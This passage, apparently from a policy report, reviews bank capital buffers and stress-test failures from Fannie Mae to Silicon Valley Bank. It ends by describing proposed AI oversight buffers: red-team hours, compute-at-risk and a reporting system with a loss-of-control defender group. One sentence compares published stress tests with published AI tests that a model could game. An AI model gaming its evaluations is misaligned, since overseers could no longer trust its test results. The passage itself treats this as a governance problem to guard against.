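The economic case for capital doesn't depend on that claim alone. Suppose an extra point of capital leaves the yearly chance of a crisis at 4.6% and only makes the slump that follows milder. On the Basel Committee's figures, the extra point costs 0.09% of output a year, so it would break even if it cut the cost of a crisis by about 2% of a year's output (0.09% ÷ 4.6%), from 63% to 61%. If crises come only once in 43 years, the cut would have to be about 4%. Faster recoveries could plausibly produce a cut of either size.

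Jordà and colleagues' result also fits unpredictable crises better than the usual argument does. A regulator who cannot tell where the next crisis will come from is unlikely to prevent every crisis, but can still affect how long the damage lasts.

### Spain's experiment with buffers

Rule changes that affect some banks more than others offer better evidence than comparisons between countries, which leave too many explanations open. The evidence is especially good if the banks lend to the same customers.

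Spain made such a change in 2000. Under a system economists call dynamic provisioning, it required banks to use a statistical formula to set aside part of their profits against loan losses that had not yet appeared. The fund grew in good years, and banks drew on it in bad years to cover losses on particular loans. The funds were technically provisions rather than equity, but they worked much like a countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) that runs by formula, so no official had to decide that a boom was under way.

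In *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) measured the effects of these buffers using 1999–2010 data from Spain's credit register, which records business loans by bank and firm. They mainly compared banks with different buffers that lent to the same firm at the same time. If a furniture maker borrows from two banks and only one cuts its credit, the furniture maker's own prospects are unlikely to be the reason.

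During the crisis, an extra percentage point of capital buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points. It also increased employment at those firms by 6 percentage points and their chance of survival by 1 percentage point.

Building the buffers did little harm to firms because banks built them in good times. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) found that the banks that had to set aside the most in 2000 cut their lending, but their customers soon borrowed elsewhere. Nine months later, there was no discernible fall in firms' total credit, and the study found no effect on their assets, employment or survival. After 2008, firms could not switch so easily because banks accepted far fewer applications from new customers, and firms whose banks had thin buffers borrowed less.

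Spain also ran something close to a test of releasing a buffer when, at the end of 2008, it suddenly lowered the minimum size of the funds from 33% to 10% of the losses implied by the formula. Banks near the old minimum gained the most freedom, and firms that borrowed from them had credit growth 6 percentage points higher than other firms. But the banks also protected themselves by shortening loans and asking for more collateral.

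The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In the 2012 version, an extra point of buffer increased employment by 2.7 points, less than half the published figure, although the estimates for credit and survival were about the same. Each bank's requirement also depended on its mix of consumer, corporate and public lending, and banks with different mixes might have fared differently anyway. The estimates are adjusted for many bank characteristics, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

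More fundamentally, comparing banks with one another cannot show whether the whole system was safe, and Spain's was not. The housing boom continued despite the rule, and in 2012 the government had to borrow about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to recapitalise Spanish banks. Firms switched lenders easily in 2000, which helps explain why the buffers were cheap to build and why they did little to restrain borrowing. Dynamic provisioning protected borrowers fairly well in the slump, but the buffers were far too small to cover the losses that followed the boom.

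Other evidence confirms how much timing matters. Dagher and colleagues reviewed studies of banks whose capital suddenly fell, or whose requirement suddenly rose, by one percentage point. These banks' lending contracted by 5 to 8 percentage points in the short run. One of the studies followed Japanese banks after the Tokyo stock market crash. When the banks' capital fell below the international minimum, their US branches cut lending to American borrowers, even though those borrowers had no connection to the crash.

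In the long run, by contrast, an extra point of required capital seems to raise the interest rate on loans by only 0.02 to 0.2 percentage points. Neither range quite fits a planned increase in requirements. The first is probably too high, because banks in trouble shrink more than healthy ones would. The second may be too low, since most of the studies behind it use small differences in capital that banks chose for themselves. But the gap between them is wide enough to support the CCyB's basic rule of building capital slowly in advance and never demanding it in the middle of a slump.

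### The pandemic as an unplanned test

In March 2020, governments responded to COVID-19 by closing much of the world economy within a few weeks. The shock came from outside the financial system, and no credit indicator had predicted it. Businesses lost their income and needed loans just as banks expected heavy losses, which is the situation the new capital buffers were meant for.

Authorities that had built up a CCyB cut it within days or weeks. Many others had nothing to cut.

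| Jurisdiction | CCyB before the pandemic | After the cuts of 2020 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Ireland | 1% | 0% | 1.5% |
| France | 0.25% | 0% | 1% |
| Netherlands | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Spain | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| United States | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The UK cut its countercyclical capital buffer rate to zero and cancelled a planned increase to 2% by the end of 2020. The Bank of England estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It also said it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year, so that banks would not limit lending for fear of having to rebuild the buffer immediately.

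Across the euro area, authorities had little capital to release. They freed a little over €20 billion by cutting the CCyB and similar buffers, and relied mainly on other relief. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks, let them hold less than the extra capital it normally recommends. It also told them they could use their conservation buffers and asked them to stop paying dividends. The Jacques Delors Centre (2021), a think tank in Berlin, concluded that Europe had accumulated too few easily releasable buffers before the pandemic. Because banks were also unwilling to use the buffers they had, European lawmakers amended banking law during the emergency.

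US regulators had no CCyB to release. They temporarily excluded government bonds and central bank reserves from large banks' leverage ratio, and they too encouraged banks to use their buffers.

### Why banks avoided using their buffers

*Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021) explains that usable buffers are meant to let banks absorb losses without depriving the economy of credit. But in 2020, banks whose capital was close to the buffer range preferred to lend less.

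The best evidence comes from *Caution* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2025), which used a register of euro-area business loans. An earlier version describes the method in detail. Couaillier and colleagues compared lending in late 2019 and late 2020 by the quarter of banks with the least room, those less than 2.6 percentage points above the buffer range, with lending by other banks. As in the Spanish study, they compared loans to the same firm.

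The banks with little room lent about 3.5% less than the others. These banks had also been less profitable and had more bad loans before the pandemic, so a second comparison used only banks that closely resembled each other. That left 76 of the original 282 comparison banks, and the gap widened to 9.2%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show that banks with little room lent less. So do the results for firms with only one bank, which the first method has to leave out.

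Firms could not fully replace the lost credit elsewhere. Those that had relied on banks near the buffer range for more than a quarter of their credit borrowed about 2.5% less than other firms and cut their staff by nearly 1% relative to them. Credit lines that banks had agreed to before the pandemic added to the pressure. When a firm draws on one, the bank's risk-weighted assets rise and its capital ratio falls. Banks near the buffer range with many unused credit lines cut their other lending more.

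Couaillier and colleagues give several reasons why a bank might not use a buffer even when its supervisor has told it to. The payout limits make it harder to pay dividends and bonuses. They can also stop interest payments on certain bonds that count as capital, and early in the pandemic some of these bonds fell more in price at banks closer to triggering the limits. Investors may also see a shrinking buffer as a sign of weakness and charge the bank more for funds. And a bank cannot be sure how its supervisor will react or how soon it will have to rebuild the buffer.

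This is a problem for the design of Basel III. Even if investors learn little from a dividend cut that the rules require, they can still learn something from a bank's entry into the buffer range, and banks seem to believe that they do. So in practice the buffer, which a bank may breach under penalty, becomes close to a hard minimum.

An AI developer required to keep some safety staff or computing capacity in reserve for emergencies could face the same difficulty. If using the reserve would damage its reputation or attract an investigation, the developer might leave it untouched in an emergency.

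Releasing a buffer avoids much of this problem because it lowers the requirement, which leaves a bank with more spare capital above it. In the euro area, cuts in requirements supported lending most at the banks with the least spare capital, and formal cuts seem to have worked better than temporary permission to fall below a target. The Basel Committee's evaluations in 2021 and 2022 also found signs that banks with little spare capital had held back on lending, although hardly any banks had needed to use their buffers.

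### How public support complicates the result

Lending to businesses grew by 12.4% on average between late 2019 and late 2020 in Couaillier and colleagues' data. The capital rules don't deserve most of the credit for this growth, because governments and central banks did so much at the same time.

State guarantees had the most direct effect. Under the older standard weights, a bank with a 9% requirement needed 9 in capital to lend 100 to a company without a credit rating. If the government guaranteed 90 of the loan and that part had a risk weight of zero, the bank needed only 0.9. A bank could therefore help its customers without using its buffer, and banks near the buffer range were more likely to make guaranteed loans. The guarantees also made up for the credit shortage at the firms that received them.

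Central banks lent cheaply to commercial banks. Couaillier and colleagues cite an estimate that lending to firms would have been 3 percentage points lower without the ECB's programme. Many borrowers could postpone their payments, and governments paid wages and supported household incomes, so the heavy loan losses that banks had expected mostly did not occur.

The researchers could adjust for many of these measures when they compared one bank with another. But no one can test whether the banking system would have survived without them, because no comparable economy went through the pandemic without support. The episode is good evidence on how willing banks are to use their buffers, but much weaker evidence on whether the buffers were large enough, since the losses that would have tested them did not occur.

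Regulators may also be less able to count on another government rescue like that of 2020, because public finances have weakened since then. The Bank of England warned in November, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), that public debt was still rising relative to output around the world, which reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks.

### The positive neutral rate

Regulators designed the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) for credit booms. In 2020, many countries had a crisis without a preceding boom, and authorities that had waited for a boom to build up the buffer had nothing to release.

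Many authorities concluded that they should keep the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) above zero in ordinary times, a policy known as a positive neutral rate. The Bank of England had done this before the pandemic, setting a neutral rate of 1% in 2016 and raising it to 2% in December 2019. The Basel Committee supported the idea as a voluntary option in 2022 and published a survey of how authorities apply it in November 2024. The international standard still does not require a neutral rate above zero.

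CCyB rates therefore vary between countries. Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen 2%, Ireland 1.5% and Australia 1%. Spain, which had no CCyB to release in 2020, introduced a rate of 0.5% in October 2025 and planned to raise it to 1% a year later. The United States has kept the older approach, and the Federal Reserve's policy is to raise the CCyB only when vulnerabilities are meaningfully above normal. By the end of 2025 it had never done so.

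Authorities also disagree about whether to add the neutral rate on top of existing requirements. When the UK raised its neutral rate to 2%, it planned to reduce other requirements for individual banks to keep their total capacity to absorb losses about the same. This turns capital that is hard to use into capital the authority can release. It costs banks little, and the evidence from 2020 suggests it is an improvement. Adding the neutral rate without reducing other requirements also gives the authority a larger total buffer, but at a higher cost. Muñoz and Smets's model supports having both a fixed and a releasable part, but there has been only one large release in practice, and public support had a larger effect than the release itself.

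With a positive neutral rate, authorities do not need to predict a crisis, but they still need to recognise one. That was easy in March 2020, when the shock was obvious, but it would have been much harder in 2007. An authority that releases the buffer too early may alarm investors and have nothing left when the real losses come. If it waits for certainty, banks may already have cut their lending. Fixed requirements avoid this problem, but banks are reluctant to use the capital held under them, so there is a good case for holding some capital in each form.

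The case for a releasable buffer is just as strong when risks are hard to tell apart, because the same CCyB would be available for any of them. In the same report of November 2026, the Bank of England described the UK banking system as resilient but warned that energy prices, public debt and the complex financing of AI investment had made it more likely that several weaknesses would cause trouble at once.

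### Two runs in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both failed in March 2023 while reporting far more capital than the rules required. The details of these failures make them weaker evidence against capital as protection than they first appear.

Silicon Valley Bank reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, against a requirement of 7%. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These have low risk weights because the issuers are very unlikely to default, but their market value falls when interest rates rise, and rates rose quickly in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they are repaid. The bank had an unrealised loss of about $15 billion on the bonds it recorded this way, nearly as much as its total equity of $16 billion. US rules also let a bank of its size leave the losses on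 its other bonds out of its regulatory capital.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new equity. Most of its depositors were technology companies and their investors, and about 94% of its roughly $170 billion in deposits was above the insured limit. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

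It is hard to call this a failure of a well-capitalised bank, because the bank had almost no capital at market prices despite its high reported capital ratio. Its reported leverage ratio of about 8% did not reveal the problem either, because both ratios use the same capital figure, which left out the loss. Regulators can correct for bad risk weights by ignoring them, but no capital ratio is reliable if it counts capital the bank has already lost.

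Credit Suisse had been through years of scandals and poor results, rather than one large hidden loss of this kind, and its clients were losing faith in it. They moved about 110 billion Swiss francs out of the bank in the last three months of 2022, yet at the end of that year it still reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1%. By mid-March 2023, investors valued its shares at about 7 billion francs in total, compared with 45 billion of equity in its accounts. This fits Haldane's finding about the predictive value of market prices.

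Credit Suisse's reported strength was partly due to lenient supervision. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that the supervisor had let the group's main bank value its subsidiaries generously, and that the bank would not have met its capital requirements otherwise. Still, Credit Suisse was probably solvent in the ordinary sense at the worst point of the run. Depositors who can withdraw their money immediately at no cost have little reason to wait and find out whether a bank is solvent. More capital makes a run less likely because depositors have less to fear, but a bank still cannot pay them all when its money is tied up in long-term assets.

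In both cases a public backstop ended the run. US authorities guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value rather than the lower market price. Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with emergency lending from the central bank and a government guarantee against some losses.

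These interventions were understandable and limited the damage. But because governments step in when a large part of the banking system is in danger, nobody has yet seen whether modern banks with capital of 15 or 20% could get through a severe crisis on their own. More studies of individual loans will not fill this gap in the evidence.

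## Stress tests compared with the events that followed

Today's better-capitalised banks have not yet faced a severe crisis without public help, so supervisors rely on stress tests, several of which can now be compared with what happened next. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Ireland's two largest banks and Dexia all passed a test and needed a rescue within months. Some of the scenarios were too mild, which is easy to fix, but that only partly explains the tests' record.

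### How a test becomes a capital requirement

In 2026 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) tested 32 large US banks over nine quarters. Its scenario was a severe global recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Unemployment always rises to at least 10% in the Fed's severe scenarios, so the assumed rise is larger when actual unemployment is low. This makes the test somewhat harder in good times, when banks can most easily raise capital.

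The Fed takes data from each bank and runs them through its own models, according to the Federal Reserve's background notes (2026). The models estimate what share of each kind of loan the bank would lose. In 2026 they projected losses of 17.1% on credit cards, 9% on business loans and 1.5% on ordinary home mortgages. They also project what the banks would go on earning, because a bank's first protection against losses is its income. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives these totals for the nine quarters:

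| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Interest, fees and other income | 2,265 |
| Running costs | −1,546 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −635 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37 |
| Losses on securities and other items | −46 |
| Profit before tax | 1 |

Together the banks would roughly break even, but their losses would exceed their income in the first year. Their combined CET1 ratio would therefore fall from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7%. The test uses the lowest ratio because a bank that fails in the fourth quarter would not receive the income projected for later quarters. All 32 banks stayed above the 4.5% minimum required to pass. First Citizens came closest to that minimum, falling from 11.2% to 6.7%.

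The Fed converts the result into a requirement through the stress capital buffer, which it adopted in a Federal Reserve rule of March 2020 to replace the fixed conservation buffer of 2.5% for large banks:

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Fed's Final "Stress Capital Buffer"* explains that the dividends are those the bank plans to pay in the fourth to seventh quarters of the test. The risk-weighted assets are those projected for the quarter when the ratio is lowest.

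A bank with risk-weighted assets of 500 and CET1 of 55 has a ratio of 11%. By the low point of the stress scenario, it has lost 25 and earned 10, leaving CET1 of 40. If its risk-weighted assets are still 500, its ratio is 8%, a fall of 3 percentage points. It also plans dividends of 2, or 0.4% of risk-weighted assets. Adding the fall and the dividends gives a buffer of 3.4%, so its total requirement is 4.5% + 3.4% = 7.9%, before any surcharge or CCyB. A bank that started at 7.9% and had the same fall and dividends would end at 4.5%. If the ratio had fallen by only 1.5 points, the fall and dividends would add up to 1.9%, but the buffer would be 2.5% because that is the floor.

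In 2026 the projected fall exceeded the 2.5-point floor at only nine of the 32 banks, so for most of the others the stress test would add little or nothing to the old fixed buffer, depending on their dividends. The 2026 results will not change any bank's requirement, because the Fed froze the buffers until 2027 while it revised its models. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 for a package of changes that includes averaging results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

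### Exploratory and reverse tests

A single scenario can miss whatever causes the next crisis, so supervisors also run exploratory tests, which examine other scenarios without setting capital requirements. Greg Feldberg, a former Fed analyst, described several to Congress. The Bank of England and the ECB ran them every other year, and in 2024 the ECB tested banks against a cyber attack. The Fed introduced its own exploratory scenarios that year. *Stress Testing* (Feldberg, 2024) reports that the structure of the Fed's main scenario had changed little over the previous decade. Supervisors can be more imaginative when the results don't affect capital requirements, but a bank that does badly in an exploratory test doesn't have to raise more capital.

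A reverse stress test starts from failure, or at least a large loss, and works back to the events that could cause it. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2026) describes the largest recent example. The ECB told 110 banks to each devise a geopolitical scenario that would reduce their CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points, without assuming any new government support. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown of trade between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan.

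The banks needed shocks of very different sizes to lose the same amount of capital. A bank that would lose that much only in an implausibly deep recession may be very safe, or its model's loss estimates may barely rise when conditions worsen, and supervisors have to examine the model to find out which. Some banks also described a severe loss of capital that barely affected their access to cash. At the median bank, the ratio of liquid assets to expected outflows fell only from 186% to 163%, still well above the 100% minimum, which is hard to believe after the bank runs of 2023.

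The banks' recovery plans had a macroprudential weakness. About 59% of the banks would cut dividends, 40% would sell asset portfolios and 22% would issue shares. Each plan looked reasonable for one bank, but ECB Banking Supervision warned that such measures may work less well if many banks try them at once. This seems the most useful result of the exercise, and an ordinary test of a single bank would not have revealed it.

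The ECB chose the 3-point target because the median loss in past European crisis years was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so the target is only moderately worse than a typical crisis year. Most banks would survive it comfortably. The exercise could affect a bank's requirements only through the supervisor's view of how well the bank is run. It therefore tested banks' ability to imagine and model a crisis more than whether they had enough capital.

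### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

In mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Congress had ordered a stress test for the two companies in 1992, and their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost a decade to finish it. The test required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit losses and large interest rate movements, plus 30% for management and operational risks. In 2002, Fannie Mae published a paper by Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors that put the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard at "effectively zero".

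Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, up to June 2008. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The scenario was too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. It also assumed that prices would rise slightly for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

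The model was a bigger problem, because OFHEO had estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues ran the original model with actual house prices and interest rates, it still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% for 2007 and 2008. The actual rate was 2 to 2.5%.

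The researchers then asked when a better test would have projected losses above the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of the guaranteed loans. With OFHEO's model and scenario, this happened in the third quarter of 2008, just as the companies collapsed. With the same model and the true fall in house prices, it would have happened at the end of 2007. With the true fall in prices and an updated model that included more information about borrowers and local conditions, it would have happened in the third quarter of 2006.

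The researchers found the two years' warning in hindsight, when they knew which scenario to use and which information had mattered. Acting on the warning would also have been hard, because the companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital or cut back their business just as the housing market turned.

Even the improved test implied that the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital at all. This was because OFHEO tested only the loans already on the books, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. OFHEO's designers decided not to include future loans, which would have required guessing how many the companies would buy and how risky they would be. A government audit agency later agreed with them because such guesses were "inherently speculative". But a test that leaves out future loans will miss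 the worst loans of a company that is becoming more reckless.

Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO left the model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Any change meant another round of public rule-making, while the companies could see which risks the model missed. The companies also had political power and spent more than $170 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, so it is hard to say how much disclosure was to blame. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed plans to publish more about the current US test. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that publishing the models and scenarios in advance risked producing an "ossified exercise" that banks could game. Anyone who publishes the tests that an AI model has to pass would face the same trade-off.

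### Why investors believed the 2009 test

The US test of 2009 is the main success in this history. In autumn 2008, the government had put tens of billions of dollars into banks that looked viable based on their accounts at the time, but investors remained nervous because they could not tell how much more the banks would lose. In February 2009, the Treasury announced that supervisors would test the 19 largest banks against a deeper recession. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury at the time, called the test an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence.

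Supervisors published the results bank by bank on 7 May. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and found that ten of the 19 banks were short of capital, by a total of $75 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion. The shortfall was $185 billion when measured from the end of 2008, but the banks had since reduced it by arranging asset sales and share conversions and by earning more than expected.

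Nine of the ten banks closed their gaps by November, and none of the 19 failed. The recession was somewhat milder than the scenario, with unemployment averaging 9.6% in 2010 rather than 10.3%. The test results led the banks to raise capital, and the Fed and the Treasury kept supporting them in other ways, so these outcomes do not show that the test accurately forecast how the banks would have fared.

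Feldberg and Metrick (2021), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, attribute the test's calming effect to its credible estimate of how much capital the banks might need. The supervisors had also found more than half of the banks short of capital, which made it hard to accuse them of hiding bad news. But they could be frank because any bank that could not raise the capital privately was entitled to get it from the Treasury. Frame and colleagues call this backstop critical to the test's credibility. Without it, officially announcing that Bank of America was $34 billion short might well have started a run.

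The Treasury never had to invest through the programme it created for this purpose. GMAC, the one bank that could not close its gap, received another $3.8 billion through the government's rescue of the car industry. The offer of public capital thus reassured investors in the other banks without the Treasury having to invest in them, much as deposit insurance can prevent a run without paying out.

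Studies of share prices suggest that investors also learned something new from the results. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) compared each bank's share price movements with those predicted from the overall market. Before the results came out, investors had mostly worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls would be. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse.

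A simple average can hide such effects because good news about some banks cancels out bad news about others. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, therefore measured the size of price movements regardless of direction, and included later tests. Share prices moved more than usual when the Fed published results, trading volumes rose, and the effects were larger at riskier and more indebted banks.

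These studies are fairly good evidence that investors learned from the tests, but they do not show that the projections were right, since share prices can also react to a mistaken official announcement. They also cannot settle whether information or public money did more to end the panic in 2009. Comparing banks with one another isolates the effect of news about each bank, but not the effect of the Treasury's offer of money, because that offer covered all 19.

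### Europe's tests before the Irish and Dexia rescues

In July 2010, European supervisors tried to repeat the American success. They tested 91 banks and found that only seven would run short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to a rescue programme of €85 billion, with up to €35 billion of it for the banks. In March 2011, the Irish central bank ran a much tougher test and found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion, about seven times the shortfall European supervisors had found across all 91 banks.

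The 2010 test largely left out the risk that worried investors most, that governments such as Greece's would not repay their debts. Banks had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but not the much larger amounts they planned to keep until repayment. If a government defaulted, a bank would lose money on both.

The newly created European Banking Authority ran a stricter test in 2011, with a narrower definition of capital, and published the results for 90 banks in July. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the required 5%. By October it could no longer borrow enough to keep operating. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

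Dexia had financed long-term bonds and loans with short-term borrowing. Its lenders withdrew because they feared losses on its government bonds, and it also had to hand over large amounts of cash as security on contracts that lost value when interest rates fell. The published test measured capital over two years, but Dexia ran out of funding in weeks. A harsher recession in the scenario might have lowered Dexia's score, but the test still would not have measured how quickly lenders could withdraw.

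Europe also lacked the public money that had made the American test credible. Each government was responsible for supporting its own banks, and some governments were close to losing the trust of investors. In Ireland, the cost of supporting the banks was a large part of the state's problem. If a supervisor had announced a very large shortfall, there might have been nobody able to cover it. This probably encouraged mild tests, although nobody can prove it. The 2011 exercise was still useful because it released thousands of figures on each bank, including its holdings of government bonds, which analysts could use to run harsher tests of their own.

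### The missing interest rate scenario

Silicon Valley Bank was not yet subject to the Fed's stress test when it failed in March 2023. Its assets had passed $100 billion in 2021, but under the phase-in rules it would not have faced the test until 2024. Even if it had been tested, the scenarios in force would probably not have exposed its vulnerability to rising interest rates. In the 2022 scenario, short-term rates stayed near zero through a deep recession, but the Fed raised its main rate above 4% by the end of that year. The main scenario for 2023, published a month before the bank failed, was another recession with falling rates. The Fed also added an exploratory shock with higher inflation that year, but applied it only to the trading books of the largest banks.

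Feldberg doubted that a Fed scenario with rising rates would have been enough. In an analysis he cited, Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, argued that higher rates would also have increased the bank's projected interest income, offsetting part of the fall in the value of its bonds. Covas had an interest in the answer, as Feldberg hinted, but the International Monetary Fund had made a similar point about stress tests in 2020. The bank's regulatory capital also left out the losses on its bonds, so a test that used the same measure would have left them out too.

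A simpler calculation would have worked better. An international standard for interest rate risk, which US regulators helped to write but never adopted, estimates how much a change in rates would reduce the value of a bank's assets minus its liabilities. It marks the bank as an outlier if the loss exceeds 15% of its Tier 1 capital. Silicon Valley Bank's annual reports, public more than a year before the run, showed that a 2-point rise in rates would reduce this value by 22% in 2020 and by 35% in 2021. The standard uses a slightly different base for its percentage, but Feldberg had no doubt that the bank would have failed it.

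The Fed's main scenario still assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, with the rate on ten-year government debt dropping by 1.8 points to 2.3% in the 2026 version. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that this excludes a recession in which inflation keeps rates high, so that loans go bad while bonds lose value and depositors leave for better returns elsewhere. It also notes that the projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026 because high interest rates helped raise banks' projected income, not because their losses fell. Higher income does make a bank safer, but the test counts the income that high rates bring while missing much of the damage they do to the value of bonds, which contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023.

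### Whether a severe scenario is enough

Defenders of stress tests can reply that a test need not predict the cause of a crisis, since equity absorbs losses of any kind. On this view, supervisors should focus on making the scenario severe rather than on choosing the right one. Frame and colleagues accept part of this argument. They see the mild scenario as an explanation for why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed despite the test, but not as a flaw in the test, because holding capital against every conceivable crash might cost more than it is worth.

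The argument is sound as far as it concerns the size of the loss. But supervisors choose only the severity of the scenario, and a model then estimates the loss, so a severe scenario doesn't guarantee a demanding test. OFHEO's model produced small losses even from the real housing crash. By contrast, when US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, far above the 10% in that year's scenario, banks' actual loan losses stayed low because governments supported borrowers.

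*Stress-testing Macro Stress Testing* (2014), by Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, explains why models tend to underestimate losses before a crisis. Crises usually begin with a fairly ordinary shock to a system that has become fragile during a boom. The models rely on data from calmer times, when similar shocks did little damage, and they mostly leave out forced sales and withdrawn loans. Booms also raise profits and asset prices, so the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. In August 2008 the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three big banks collapsed that October.

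The three economists concluded that stress tests give poor early warning in quiet times but can be quite effective in managing a crisis. The cases here fit that conclusion well, though there are few of them. In 2009 everybody knew that the banks were in trouble and roughly why, and supervisors only had to estimate how much capital was missing.

The choice of scenario also determines which banks have to hold more capital. Credit card lenders suffer large loan losses in a deep recession. In the 2026 test, Synchrony loses 20.7% of its loans, while Charles Schwab, which holds many bonds, loses 0.7% and its capital ratio never falls below its starting level. In March 2023, Schwab's shares dropped sharply because investors feared losses on its bonds. Making the recession twice as deep would raise Synchrony's capital requirement, but it would not test for the bond losses that Schwab's investors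 feared.

A supervisor who wants protection against unknown causes can avoid some of these problems by choosing the size of the loss directly. The 2.5% floor in the US buffer and the ECB's 3-point target both do this, although they are small compared with the 15 to 23% total capital ratios that Dagher and colleagues derived from past crises. The size of the loss is still a judgement based on history, but it no longer depends on a model that may estimate a small loss from a disaster. Scenarios are then most useful for finding the banks that would lose more than the standard amount, which requires many different scenarios, including some in which interest rates rise.

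## Proposals for buffers at AI developers

Bank supervisors agree on what capital is, even though they disagree about how much a bank needs. People who want similar buffers for AI developers have not agreed on what a developer would hold. Some propose safety testing and limits on what a model may do, some propose money, and others would rely on new international bodies. No regulator requires any of these buffers, and nobody has tried one in a pilot or an accident.

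A bank's equity both discourages losses and covers them when they happen. Most of the AI proposals only try to make accidents less likely. That may be well worth doing, but it leaves few resources for dealing with an accident that nobody foresaw.

### Safety testing and operating limits

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the fullest adaptation of Basel III to AI. It covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. These models are often more capable than the released versions, and most existing rules apply only once a model is released.

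Half of the scheme is a reporting system. Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass them to standing groups of defenders. One group would handle cyber attacks, another biological and chemical threats, a third loss of control, and a fourth theft and sabotage. Each would agree in advance on responses, such as cutting a model off from the network. The coordinator could also notice when the same attack works on two developers' models, which neither developer would see alone.

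The other half consists of "safety buffers" based on three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it has as much freedom to act as the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it can affect as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed system.

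Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

Independence is at most 1. Access is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can train it further, and 0.4 or 0.2 for those who can only send it questions, depending on how many they may send.

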